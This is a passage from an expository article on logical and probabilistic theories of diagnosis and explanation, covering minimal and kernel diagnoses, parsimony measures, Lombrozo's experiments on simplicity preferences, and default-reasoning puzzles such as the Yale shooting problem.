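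If we measure the output of M2 and find 5, none of the four diagnoses explains all the observations. M2 must be abnormal. A1 should now output 5 + 6 = 11 but gives 10, so M1 or A1 must also be abnormal. A2 should also output 11 but gives 12, so M3 or A2 must be abnormal. This gives four new minimal diagnoses, each with three components. Each contains one of the old diagnoses, because a set that explains both the old and new observations also explains the old ones, and every explanation of the old ones contains a minimal one.

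### When the theory describes faults

The proof relied on abnormal components being free to do anything, but engineers often know how parts fail. In *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) show what happens when the theory includes such knowledge, using an example with two inverters in series, I1 and I2. A normal inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if the input is 0, I1 should output 1 and I2 should output 0. Suppose the input is 0 and the final output is 1.

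If abnormal inverters can do anything, there are three explanations: I1 is faulty, I2 is faulty, or both are. Now suppose that an inverter can fail in only one way, by passing its input through unchanged:

Inverter(x) ∧ Ab(x) → out(x) = in(x)

| Inverters assumed abnormal | Signal after I1 | Signal after I2 | Consistent with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | no |
| I1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| I2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
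| I1 and I2 | 0 | 0 | no |

Either fault alone explains the output, but both together do not, because they cancel out. The proof fails at step 3. Marking I2 as abnormal still switches off the rule for normal inverters, but it also switches on the new rule, which the old signals do not satisfy. The result is the same in De Kleer and colleagues' own version, which also allows a faulty inverter's output to be stuck at 0. There, a faulty I2 that outputs 1 must be passing a 1 through, but a faulty I1 with input 0 can output only 0.

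The same theory gives a stranger result if the final output is 0, the correct value. The table shows that this output is consistent with no faults and with two faults, but not with one. The only minimal diagnosis is therefore the empty set. Adding one inverter to it gives a set that is not a diagnosis, and adding the other as well gives a diagnosis again. De Kleer and colleagues take this case from Olivier Raiman, whose system counted a component as abnormal only if it was misbehaving on the current input. Each inverter is an alibi for the other, meaning that if one is working, the other must be too.

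In both cases the minimal diagnoses are still correct, but they no longer determine which other explanations are valid. In the journal version of the paper, de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1992) use the name Minimal Diagnosis Hypothesis for the assumption that every set containing a minimal diagnosis is also an explanation, and note that much earlier work had taken it for granted.

### Partial and kernel diagnoses

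De Kleer and colleagues respond by recording which components must be normal as well as which must be abnormal. A partial diagnosis assigns a status, normal or abnormal, to some of the components, and gives an explanation whichever statuses we assign to the rest. A kernel diagnosis is a partial diagnosis that stops being one if we drop any of its assignments. A full assignment of statuses is an explanation exactly when it agrees with at least one kernel diagnosis.

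When faulty inverters can do anything, the kernel diagnoses for output 1 are Ab(I1) and Ab(I2), each of which leaves the other inverter's status open. When faulty inverters pass their input through, the kernel diagnoses are

Ab(I1) ∧ ¬Ab(I2)

¬Ab(I1) ∧ Ab(I2)

and neither leaves anything open.

To compute kernel diagnoses, de Kleer and colleagues broaden the definition of a conflict. Reiter's conflict set {I1, I2} means that I1 or I2 is abnormal. With the rule for faulty inverters, the theory and the observation also entail that I1 or I2 is normal. Taking one part from each statement in every possible way gives four combinations. Two are contradictory because they make the same inverter both normal and abnormal, and the other two are the kernel diagnoses. In larger cases, we would also delete any combination that only adds assignments to another.

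This description can be longer than a list of minimal diagnoses. De Kleer and colleagues return to the device with three multipliers and two adders, and now count a component as abnormal only if its output is wrong. The four minimal diagnoses stay the same, but there are six kernel diagnoses. In one of them, M1, M3 and A2 are all abnormal. M1 alone explains the observations, but M1 with A2 does not, because A2 would then be adding 6 and 6 and correctly returning 12. If M3 is also abnormal, the three together are an explanation again, because A2's error cancels M3's.

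Some kernel diagnoses may also be redundant. If all we know about three components is that at least one is abnormal and at least one is normal, there are six kernel diagnoses, but three of them can cover every explanation. In the worst case, there are exponentially more kernel diagnoses than explanations.

The 1992 version extends the idea to entailment-based explanation by requiring that the assigned statuses, the theory and the inputs entail the outputs, whatever the statuses of the remaining components. For the inverters that pass their input through, this condition selects the same two kernel diagnoses, because the theory allows only one output once we fix the status of both inverters.

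### When minimal diagnoses are enough

De Kleer and colleagues prove that the minimal diagnoses describe all the explanations exactly when every minimal conflict is positive, meaning that it consists only of claims that a component is abnormal, joined by "or". The conflict "I1 or I2 is normal" is not positive, so the inverters fail the test. We have to find the conflicts before we can apply the test, and De Kleer and colleagues know of no simple way to determine the answer directly from the theory.

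It does give two sufficient conditions. The stricter one, Ignorance of Abnormal Behavior, holds when the theory has no rule for concluding anything from a component being abnormal. The adder and the rule about the six birds both meet this condition.

Limited Knowledge of Abnormal Behavior is a more permissive condition. If the theory and the observation allow a component to be abnormal, and also allow some assignment of statuses to other components, they must allow both together. When the condition holds, we can take any explanation, add any component that could be abnormal, and still have an explanation. The inverters violate the condition because either can be abnormal, but not both.

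Sherlock, a diagnosis program that de Kleer and Brian Williams described in 1989, meets the permissive condition even though it lists particular faults. In Sherlock, an abnormal inverter has its output stuck at 1 or stuck at 0, or behaves in some unknown way. If we also allow an unknown fault in the inverters that pass their input through, I1 could fail in an unknown way and output 1, and I2 could pass the 1 along, so the explanation with two faults is valid again.

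Once an unknown fault is allowed, the list of known faults adds no logical information, as de Kleer and colleagues acknowledge, because an abnormal component can again do anything. The list is still useful in Sherlock, which assigns probabilities to faults and gives the unknown one a very small probability. If the theory instead states that its list of faults is complete, it can rule out explanations by logic alone, but the minimal diagnoses may then fail to represent all the other diagnoses.

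### Faults that repeat or come in order

A set of faulty components is a natural explanation for a circuit's wrong output, since each gate is either faulty or not. In a system that changes over time, the same fault can happen several times, and the order of faults can matter. When a circuit breaker in a power network opens, it can cause a later voltage drop on the line it protects. An unexplained breaker opening followed by an unexplained voltage drop therefore means something different from the same two events in the reverse order.

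Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux (2023), in *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, generalise Reiter's theory to cover such cases. They start with any collection of hypotheses and an order of preference among them. A hypothesis is a candidate if it is consistent with the system model and the observation. The minimal diagnosis consists of the candidates to which no other candidate is preferred, and for each candidate it leaves out, it must include one that is at least as good.

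Reiter's theory is the special case in which hypotheses are sets of faults and a set is preferred to any set that contains it. If hypotheses count how often each fault occurred, one is preferred to another if no fault occurs more often in it. If hypotheses are sequences of faults, the sequence a, b is preferred to c, a, d, b, because the longer sequence contains a and b in the same order.

A minimal diagnosis does not always exist under this definition. Suppose a sensor's reading has drifted by an unknown amount, we prefer smaller drifts, and every drift greater than zero is consistent with what we saw. Whichever drift we choose, a smaller one is also a candidate, so none is minimal. Grastien and colleagues prove that a minimal diagnosis exists and is finite whenever every non-empty collection of hypotheses has at least one minimal member but only finitely many. Sets, counts and sequences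 of a finite number of faults meet this condition.

Grastien and colleagues' algorithms still use conflicts, which now rule out whole regions of the hypothesis space. The algorithms solved real power-system alarm problems that earlier methods could not. Kernel diagnoses carry over less well. Suppose the observations show that one fault never occurred and another occurred an odd number of times. Each kernel diagnosis can cover only one odd number, so there are infinitely many of them. There is only one minimal diagnosis, that the second fault occurred once. Grastien and colleagues prefer it for that reason, although it does not show that three occurrences would also fit the observations and two would not.

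## Ways to compare explanations for simplicity

Reiter's Principle of Parsimony excludes any explanation that contains a smaller one. The faulty adder still has three minimal diagnoses, one with a single faulty gate and two with a pair, and the principle does not rank them. Preferring one faulty gate to two requires another measure. At least six measures are called parsimony, and they can select different explanations of the same observation.

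| Measure | An explanation is best if |
|---|---|
| Subset-minimal | it contains no smaller explanation |
| Least presumptive | no other explanation is logically weaker |
| Minimal abnormality | no other explanation makes weaker conjectures, or equally strong conjectures with weaker defaults |
| Fewest assumptions | no other explanation has fewer assumptions |
| Lowest weighted cost | no other explanation has a lower total, once each assumption has a cost |
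| Shortest statement | we cannot write any other explanation with fewer symbols |

### Three orderings from logic

Poole defined the first three in 1989 for Theorist, where an explanation consists of conjectures and defaults that, together with the facts, entail the observation. He could think of no situation in which anyone would want unneeded assumptions. He also proved that if some explanation is true, then some subset-minimal explanation is true, so we lose nothing by keeping only the subset-minimal ones.

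If every assumption in an explanation is true, then some subset-minimal explanation is also true. A proof of the observation uses only finitely many of the assumptions, so we can discard the rest. We can then keep discarding assumptions until removing any one more would make the observation unprovable. The remaining set is subset-minimal, and its assumptions are true because they all belonged to the original explanation.

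This is consistent with the example with three multipliers, where a new measurement ruled out all four minimal diagnoses. Each of those diagnoses includes the assumption that every component outside it is normal, and the measurement contradicted that assumption.

Subset-minimality compares two explanations only when one contains the other, whereas the least presumptive ordering compares what they imply. E₁ is less presumptive than E₂ if the facts and E₂ entail E₁, but the facts and E₁ do not entail E₂. Suppose a patient has a sore leg, a broken leg typically produces a sore leg, and anyone with a broken tibia has a broken leg. We can explain the soreness by conjecturing a broken leg or a broken tibia. Neither explanation contains the other, so both are subset-minimal. Only the broken leg is least presumptive, because a broken tibia implies a broken leg but not vice versa.

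Every least presumptive explanation is logically equivalent to a subset-minimal one. Removing its needless assumptions leaves an explanation that must still entail the original, since otherwise it would be less presumptive. However, there may be no least presumptive explanation. Suppose that whenever a whole number has a certain property, so does the next, and that the observation follows if any number has it. Conjecturing that 1 has the property is less presumptive than conjecturing that 0 does, conjecturing that 2 does is less presumptive still, and so on without end.

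The minimal-abnormality ordering compares conjectures before defaults. Let E₁ consist of conjectures P₁ and defaults D₁, let E₂ consist of P₂ and D₂, and let F be the facts. E₁ is less abnormal than E₂ if F ∪ E₂ entails P₁ and one of these conditions holds:

- F ∪ E₁ does not entail P₂, so E₁ conjectures less.
- F ∪ E₁ entails P₂, so the conjectures are equally strong, and F ∪ E₂ entails D₁, so E₁ needs no stronger defaults.

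Poole linked this ordering to the maxim "if there is nothing wrong, don't fix it".

He proved that every minimal-abnormality explanation is also least presumptive. Suppose E₂ is a minimal-abnormality explanation and some E₁ is less presumptive. Then F ∪ E₂ entails both P₁ and D₁, while F ∪ E₁ does not entail some part of E₂. If that part is a conjecture, E₁ has weaker conjectures than E₂. If F ∪ E₁ entails all of E₂'s conjectures but not all of its defaults, the conjectures are equally strong and E₁ has weaker defaults. In both cases E₁ is less abnormal than E₂, which contradicts the assumption that E₂ has minimal abnormality.

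The converse is false, as another of Poole's examples shows. Birds typically fly, emus typically do not, and flying emus typically do. Flying emus are emus, and emus are birds. The facts also make every emu an exception to the default about birds, and every flying emu an exception to the default about emus. We see Tweety fly, and there are two explanations:

1. Tweety is a bird, and the default about birds applies to her.
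2. Tweety is a flying emu, and the default about flying emus applies to her.

The second explanation does not entail the first, because a flying emu is a bird to which the default about birds does not apply. The first does not entail the second either, so both are least presumptive. The minimal-abnormality ordering selects only the first, because "flying emu" entails "bird" but not the reverse. If Tweety is a flying emu, the first explanation is false and the ordering has excluded the true one. Poole accepted this risk because he did not want to conjecture anything abnormal without evidence. The choice is reasonable if flying emus are rare, but the ordering does not depend on how rare they are.

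The weakest explanation may also be less useful than a stronger one. Poole imagines a program that guesses people's interests. People interested in logic typically borrow logic books, people interested in computer science typically write programs, and people interested in formal AI are typically interested in both subjects. If a person borrows logic books and writes programs, the least presumptive explanation is that they are interested in logic and in computer science. An interest in formal AI would account for both interests, and Poole thought one could argue that it is the better explanation because it is more fundamental.

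A weaker explanation is always at least as probable as a stronger one that entails it, so anyone who prefers formal AI here gives up some probability in return for a common cause.

In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) found across four experiments that people's preferences between explanations followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total number of causes. They asked participants to diagnose aliens. In one version, two diseases together cause an alien's symptoms, and a third disease can cause both of those diseases. An explanation with all three diseases has more causes but leaves only one unexplained, whereas an explanation in which the two diseases arose without the third leaves both unexplained. Evidence that the other explanation was more probable weakened people's preference for the one with fewer unexplained causes but did not eliminate it.

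### Counting and weighing assumptions

Poole refused to rank explanations by counting their assumptions, because a slight change in how we write the theory can change which one ranks first. In his example about interests, the explanation by formal AI needs one conjecture and its rival needs two. If we also count defaults, each needs four assumptions, because the first uses an extra default to derive an interest in logic and computer science. If we then split that default into one for each subject, the formal AI explanation needs five assumptions and its rival still needs four.

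He also objected that counting always prefers one rare disease to two common ones. We can avoid this by giving each assumption its own cost and choosing the explanation with the lowest total, a method called cost-based abduction. *A linear constraint satisfaction approach to cost-based abduction* gives the example of a house that is dark and quiet. The possible assumptions are that nobody is home (cost 7), nothing on television is worth watching (6), there is a blackout (10), and the radio is playing bad songs (3). Assuming that nobody is home explains everything at a cost of 7. The two lower-cost assumptions are not enough on their own, and together they cost 9.

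The result depends on where the costs come from. In *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, Charniak and Shimony (1990) derived them from probabilities and proved that the explanation with the lowest cost is then the most probable one in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on its causes.

### When two causes are more probable than one

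Boutilier and Becher describe choosing the minimal diagnosis as an attempt to pick the most probable one without using numbers. We can check when a diagnosis with fewer faults is more probable if we assign probabilities to the faults.

Let p be the probability that a component is faulty, which may differ between components, and suppose that components fail independently. An explanation X assumes that the components in X are faulty and all others work. *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search* (2020) gives the usual formula for its probability:

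P(X) = (product of p over the components in X) × (product of 1 − p over all other components)

If we divide by the product of 1 − p over all components, which is the same for every explanation, we are left with the product of p/(1 − p) over the components in X. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of a fault, so the most probable explanation is the one whose odds have the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the largest into the smallest. The most probable explanation therefore minimises

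the sum of log((1 − p)/p) over the components in X

This is a weighted cost. It agrees with the more general cost in *Using the simple cost model for MI*, a University of Washington lecture slide on diagnosis. The slide assigns zero cost to a component's most probable state and higher costs to less probable states.

The formula ranks explanations by their prior probability. The observation doesn't change this ranking if it is equally likely under every explanation. This is true of entailment-based explanations, because each makes the observation certain. A consistency-based explanation may not determine how likely the observation is, and then the ranking needs a further assumption.

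Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 always causes both. Two other diseases, each affecting 1 person in 20, always cause one symptom each. Nothing else causes either symptom.

| Explanation | Number of diseases | Product of odds | Cost, in base-10 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rare disease | 1 | 1/999 | 3.00 |
| the two common diseases | 2 | 1/19 × 1/19 = 1/361 | 2.56 |

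Counting selects the rare disease, but the two common diseases are 999/361, or about 2.8, times as probable. Given the symptoms, the patient has about a 71% chance of having just the two common diseases and about a 26% chance of having just the rare one. The rare disease would be the more probable explanation only if it affected more than 1 person in 362.

Counting faults identifies the most probable explanation when the faults are independent and all have the same probability, below one half. Each added fault then makes an explanation less probable by the same factor, so the explanation with the fewest faults is the most probable. *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* identifies counting as this special case of choosing the most probable diagnosis. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) sets the probabilities so that a search for the most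 probable diagnoses finds those with the fewest faults first. If the shared probability is above one half, each added fault makes an explanation more probable.

According to *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022), counting faults is a good approximation even when their probabilities differ, as long as they all lie between a and b, where a is much larger than b². The least probable single fault is then more probable than any pair. Electronic components can have fault probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁰, so a second fault makes an explanation far less probable.

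However, the condition guarantees only that one fault is more probable than two. Suppose a is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, so that a is ten times b². Two faults of probability a have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while three of probability b have 10⁻⁹, so the three faults are ten times as probable. To guarantee that k faults are more probable than k + 1, aᵏ must be larger than bᵏ⁺¹, which requires a and b to be closer together as k grows.

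### Parsimonious covering

So far each cause has always produced its effects, but diseases often do not. Yun Peng and James Reggia developed a theory of diagnosis for such cases, called parsimonious covering. In *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Peng and Reggia 1986), the background theory lists disorders, symptoms, and which disorders may cause which symptoms. A cover is a set of disorders that could, between them, cause every symptom present. A cover doesn't have to entail the symptoms, so it is a weaker kind of explanation than Theorist's.

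Peng and Reggia's small example has four disorders and a patient with symptoms m1 and m3. Disorder d1 can cause both symptoms, d2 can cause m1, d3 can cause m3, and d4 can cause neither. Peng and Reggia call five of the ten covers relevant because they contain only disorders that could cause at least one of the patient's symptoms. Two covers, {d1} and {d2, d3}, are subset-minimal, and {d1} has the fewest disorders.

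To find out which cover is most probable, they give each disorder a prior probability, and each link between a disorder and a symptom a strength, which is the probability that the disorder causes the symptom when it is present. The relative likelihood of a cover is a product of three factors:

| Cover | Probability of causing m1 and m3 | Probability of causing no absent symptom | Product of prior odds | Relative likelihood |
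|---|---|---|---|---|
| {d1} | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| {d2, d3} | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| {d1, d2, d3} | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.00028 | 0.000026 |

The cover with two disorders is about 300 times as likely as the cover with one. The prior odds account for a factor of less than 3. Most of the difference arises because d1 rarely causes m1 or m3 and usually causes another symptom that the patient does not have.

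Peng and Reggia conclude that choosing the fewest disorders is reasonable only if all disorders are rare and about equally probable, and the links are fairly strong. In medicine, prior probabilities and link strengths can vary by a factor of up to a million, so Peng and Reggia prefer subset-minimal covers.

Even the subset-minimal covers can miss the most probable explanation. Adding a disorder can make a cover more probable if the disorder is fairly common and much more likely to cause a symptom than those already in the cover. In the example, {d1, d3} is more likely than {d1}, because d3 is common and usually causes m3, whereas d1 rarely does. {d2, d3} is more likely than both, but in other cases the most likely cover could be one that is not subset-minimal. The proposed remedy is to find a few of the most likely subset-minimal covers and then check whether adding a disorder makes any of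 them more likely. Adding a disorder that cannot cause any of the present symptoms helps only if its prior probability is above one half.

### What an explanation leaves open

In Peng and Reggia's account, adding a disorder to an explanation can make it more probable. Their {d1} means that d1 is present and every other disorder is absent, so {d1, d3} contradicts {d1} rather than strengthening it. This is consistent with the requirement that Neufeld and Poole (1987) set for any useful ranking in *Towards solving the multiple extension problem*, which is that a stronger explanation never ranks above a weaker one that it entails. Probability meets this requirement.

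*What is an Optimal Diagnosis?* (Poole and Provan, 1990) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Four gates, a, b, c and d, should all be open, but each can fail by closing. They fail independently, with probabilities 0.016, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1. Current flows only if a has failed, or b has failed together with c or d. We observe a current.

| Hypothesis | Probability if we leave the other gates open to question | Probability if we also assume that the others work |
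|---|---|---|
| a has failed | 0.409 | 0.2816 |
| b and c have failed | 0.383 | 0.3395 |
| b and d have failed | 0.256 | 0.2138 |

The middle column ranks hypotheses by the product of the probabilities p, which puts the single fault a first, with 0.016 against 0.015 for the pair b and c. The last column ranks them by the product of the odds, which puts the pair first, with about 0.0196 against 0.0163 for a. The two rankings nearly coincide when faults are rare, and in the example of the three diseases the pair of common diseases ranks first under both.

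Assuming a status for everything has a further drawback, which Poole and Provan illustrate with a patient who has either flu or yellow fever. Suppose we add a variable for where she was two weeks ago, with 100 equally probable places, one of which is Africa. If she was in Africa, she certainly has yellow fever, and if she was anywhere else, she has flu with probability 0.9. Flu is then about 89% probable. But "yellow fever, and she was in Africa" has a probability of 1%, while "flu, and she was in this place" has at most 0.9% for any one place. The most probable complete description therefore includes yellow fever, even though flu is much more probable.

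Poole and Provan argue that the right definition of the best diagnosis depends on what we will do with it. Suppose we gain $1 for repairing a gate that has failed, and lose $1 for repairing one that has not. Only gate b, which has failed with probability 0.632, is worth repairing, although a fault in b alone could not produce the current. If leaving a failed gate in place costs $10, we should repair all four. We can make both decisions from the probability that each gate has failed, without finding the best explanation.

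### The shortest statement

Another measure of simplicity is the length of an explanation when written as a rule. One formal version is Kolmogorov complexity, which Pacer and Lombrozo describe as the length of the shortest program in a universal language that generates an object.

A shorter explanation can assume more exceptions. For the six birds, the formula Swims(x) defines the exceptions more briefly than the list "x is e or x is f". But the formula also covers d, so it makes three birds abnormal instead of two, and its set of abnormal birds is not subset-minimal. If there were a hundred swimming birds that did not fly, the list would need a hundred names, while the formula would stay the same length.

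The length also depends on the vocabulary. If the language had a predicate true only of e and f, we could define the exceptions with one symbol and mark only two birds, but we would have built the answer into the language.

If we write each assumption of probability p in log₂(1/p) binary digits, shorter explanations are more probable. The rare disease takes about 10.0 digits, and the two common ones take 4.3 each, or 8.6 together, so the two common diseases are the more probable explanation. Counting the symbols in a formula doesn't guarantee this, because a short formula may describe something improbable.

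### How people weigh one cause against two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how strongly people prefer explanations with a single cause. Students diagnosed an alien that had two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them.

In the first experiment, with 48 participants, one group was not told how common the diseases were, and 96% of that group chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. If all three diseases are equally common and each affects fewer than half of the population, one disease is more probable than two, so this result doesn't show a bias. Of those who chose the single disease, 39% said they did so because it was more probable, and another 39% because it was enough to account for the symptoms.

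The second experiment gave 144 participants the number of aliens, out of 750, with each disease. Lombrozo varied these numbers across eight conditions, from one in which the single disease was 15 times as probable as the pair to one in which the pair was 10 times as probable. Each participant saw one condition. In the third experiment, 108 participants watched a series of screens showing which of 75 aliens had tested positive for each disease, without being given totals.

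| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Chose the single disease, given numbers | Chose the single disease, shown cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Participants took account of probability but started with a preference for a single cause. Lombrozo fitted a model to the second experiment's results and estimated that participants treated the single cause as about four times as probable as it was according to the numbers given, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 6. The preference was weaker in the third experiment.

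The last row is striking because, of the 750 aliens in the second experiment, 610 had one common disease, 620 had the other, and only 50 had the rare one. An alien picked at random would probably have had both common diseases. Lombrozo calculated her ratios without assuming that the diseases an explanation leaves out were absent. Had she assumed it, the pair would have been about 290 times as probable as the single disease, so her figures understate how improbable the participants' choice was if the explanations are read that way.

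People who chose the single disease tended to remember it as more common than it was. In the third experiment, when the pair was twice as probable, they estimated on average that 19% of aliens had the single disease, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Both groups estimated the other two diseases about equally well, so the first group was not simply worse at estimating. Lombrozo concluded that choosing the explanation had probably inflated the estimate.

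Most participants in the second experiment could calculate a joint probability when a separate problem asked for one, but those who could were hardly more likely to choose the pair. The fourth experiment tested whether people would use the probability if they did not have to calculate it. Lombrozo repeated the condition in which the single disease was two thirds as probable as the pair, but also told participants how many aliens had each combination of diseases. With this information, 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% without it. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without the extra information, reduced the figure only to 46%, which was not statistically significant. So people seem to rely on the number of causes mainly when they would otherwise have to calculate the joint probability themselves.

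The preference also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a later experiment with 544 adults. They strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when a single effect could come either from one cause or from two causes acting together, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

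## When the least abnormal explanation is wrong or not unique

Minimising abnormality gave a single answer for the six birds because there was only one default and we had seen which birds flew. When two defaults conflict, or when one default covers a sequence of events, the least abnormal explanation can be false, or several explanations can be minimal.

### Two defaults about one penguin

Suppose that "penguins do not fly" is a default, as "birds fly" is, and give each rule its own abnormality predicate:

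∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab₁(x) → Flies(x))

∀x (Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ab₂(x) → ¬Flies(x))

Every penguin is a bird, without exception, and Tweety is a penguin. She cannot both fly and not fly, so she must be an exception to at least one of the rules that birds fly and that penguins do not. If we assume only Ab₁(Tweety), she does not fly, and if we assume only Ab₂(Tweety), she does. Each explanation contains one exception, so we cannot choose between them by counting exceptions or by subset-minimality. Yet most people would say that Tweety does not fly, because the rule about penguins is more specific.

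Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, defined "more specific" precisely. Some earlier programs had settled conflicts between rules by following the shortest chain of rules, which goes wrong when someone adds a redundant rule that shortens a chain. Poole instead asks when each rule would apply. He separates necessary facts, such as "every penguin is a bird", from contingent facts, which happen to be true in the present case, such as "Tweety is a penguin". He then sets the contingent facts aside and tries other possible facts.

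Let D₁ be a set of defaults that leads to the conclusion g₁, and D₂ a set that leads to g₂. D₁ is more general than D₂ if there is a possible fact p for which, given the necessary facts,

- p and D₁ entail g₁,
- p and D₂ do not entail g₂, and
- p and D₂ do not entail g₁.

The last condition excludes any p that gives us g₁ without help from D₁, such as g₁ itself.

The bird rule is more general than the penguin rule because, given only Bird(Tweety), the bird rule proves that Tweety flies and the penguin rule proves nothing. The reverse would require a fact from which only the penguin rule proves anything. Penguin(Tweety) fails because it makes her a bird, and the bird rule then proves that she flies. ¬Flies(Tweety) fails because it is the penguin rule's own conclusion. Any other candidate would have to entail one of these two. The penguin rule is therefore strictly more specific, and Poole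 accepts its conclusion.

The test correctly gives a tie for Nixon. "Nixon is a Republican" lets only one of the rules apply and "Nixon is a Quaker" lets only the other apply, so each rule counts as more general than the other.

The test can also give a tie where we want an answer. Poole shows this with abstract letters, and the same problem arises with penguins. Suppose Tweety and Pablo are both penguins. If neither flies, a low fence will hold them, and if both fly, they can migrate together. We expect the fence to be enough. But let p be "Tweety is a penguin and Pablo does not fly". From p, the penguin rules prove that the fence is enough, and the bird rules prove neither conclusion. Each set of rules therefore counts as more general than the other, and the preference for the penguin rules disappears, although the test settles the question for each penguin separately.

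McCarthy's treatment of ostriches suggests another solution, adding the axiom ∀x (Penguin(x) → Ab₁(x)). The theory then entails Ab₁(Tweety), and marking her as an exception to the penguin rule as well would be unnecessary. Poole objected that anyone who adds a specific rule must then also amend the general one, which his own test does not require.

McCarthy also briefly explored prioritised circumscription, in which we minimise some abnormality predicates before others. No penguin needs to be an exception to the penguin rule, so if we minimise Ab₂ first, we keep only the situations in which none is. Tweety does not fly in any of these, so she has to be an exception to the bird rule even when we then minimise Ab₁. If we minimised in the opposite order, she would fly, so the answer depends on an order that we must supply.

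Priorities need not follow specificity. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) uses them in a theory of moving blocks with two defaults: a move succeeds unless something prevents it, and facts stay as they are unless an action changes them. A successful move is an exception to the second default, so we could avoid all such exceptions by assuming that every move fails. To prevent this, Baker and Ginsberg first minimise obstacles to moves and only then minimise changes.

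### The gun that unloads itself

The default that facts stay as they are was McCarthy's answer to the frame problem. In ordinary logic, we would need an axiom for almost every pair of a fact and an event, to state for instance that people who are awake are still awake after breakfast. McCarthy replaced these with a single rule:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s))

If fact f holds at moment s, and event e is not abnormal with respect to f at s, then f still holds after e. Minimising Ab was meant to ensure that nothing changes without a reason.

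Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a small example that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. A man is alive at moment S₀. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Apart from McCarthy's rule, the theory has three axioms:

1. The man is alive at S₀.
2. After a load event, the gun is loaded.
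3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the man is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive.

By axiom 2, the gun is loaded at S₁. If it is still loaded at S₂, axiom 3 gives Ab(alive, shoot, S₂). If it is no longer loaded at S₂, after the wait, McCarthy's rule gives Ab(loaded, wait, S₁). So at least one of these exceptions must hold, and either alone is enough.

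| Moment | Event just before | Intended history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | none | alive | alive |
| S₁ | load | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂ | wait | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃ | shoot | dead | alive |
| Only exception | | the shot ends his life | waiting unloads the gun |

Hanks and McDermott meant waiting to be uneventful, and no axiom connects it with unloading the gun. Both histories are still minimal, and circumscription entails only what is true in both. We can conclude that the man is alive until the shot, but not that the shot kills him.

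In the Nixon example two defaults contradict each other, but here a single default conflicts with itself. If we work forwards in time, we assume that waiting is normal, so the gun stays loaded, and we deduce that the shot is abnormal. If we work backwards, we assume that the shot is normal, so the man survives. By axiom 3 the gun was then not loaded, and we deduce that waiting was abnormal. Reiter's default logic has the same problem, since it gives one extension for each history. In notes from January 1986, preserved in the SAILDART archive, McCarthy conceded that circumscription with the existing abnormality theories did not always do what was wanted, and he was not yet sure whether to change circumscription or the theories.

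Preferring the history with the fewest exceptions can make matters worse. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, uses a version in which firing a loaded gun also empties it. John is alive and the gun is loaded at time 1, and someone fires it at time 3. In the intended history, John dies and the gun becomes empty at time 4. In the rival history, the only change is that the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded before the shot. Both histories are subset-minimal, but the rival has fewer exceptions, so counting selects the wrong one.

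### Change as late as possible

One reply is to prefer histories in which change happens as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott credit this idea of "chronologically minimal" histories to Yoav Shoham, and Kautz defines it formally. In Kautz's ordering, one history is better than another if, at the earliest time when they differ in what changes, the facts that change in it are a proper subset of those that change in the other. In the shooting example, the gun becomes unloaded at time 2 or 3 in the rival history, and nothing changes by then in the intended one. The intended history, in which John dies, is therefore better.

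Hanks and McDermott could not express this preference in any published form of circumscription. Prioritised circumscription ranks one predicate above another, but both exceptions here belong to the same predicate and differ only in when they occur. Vladimir Lifschitz had drafted a version that could express the preference by minimising a predicate one point at a time in a stated order.

Kautz himself gave a counterexample to the ordering. I park my car in the morning and later learn that it is gone. The ordering makes changes happen as late as possible, so it implies that the car stayed in the parking lot until just before I found out. But I have no reason to believe that, since someone could have stolen it five minutes after I left. Kautz concluded that we need a richer theory of causation. He thought the ordering often works because causes come before their effects, so considering earlier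 times first usually means considering causes first.

Baker and Ginsberg describe another failure, which they call the murder mystery and adapt from a similar example of Kautz's. Fred is alive, someone fires a gun at him and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. We don't know whether the gun was loaded. The obvious explanation is that it was loaded and the shot killed him. But if we prefer change to happen as late as possible, Fred survives the shot and dies during the wait. If we prefer early change instead, he dies at the shot, but we still cannot conclude that the gun was loaded. The axioms include a rule that a loaded gun kills but no rule that only a loaded gun does, so Fred's death could be an unexplained exception.

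### Changes that need a cause

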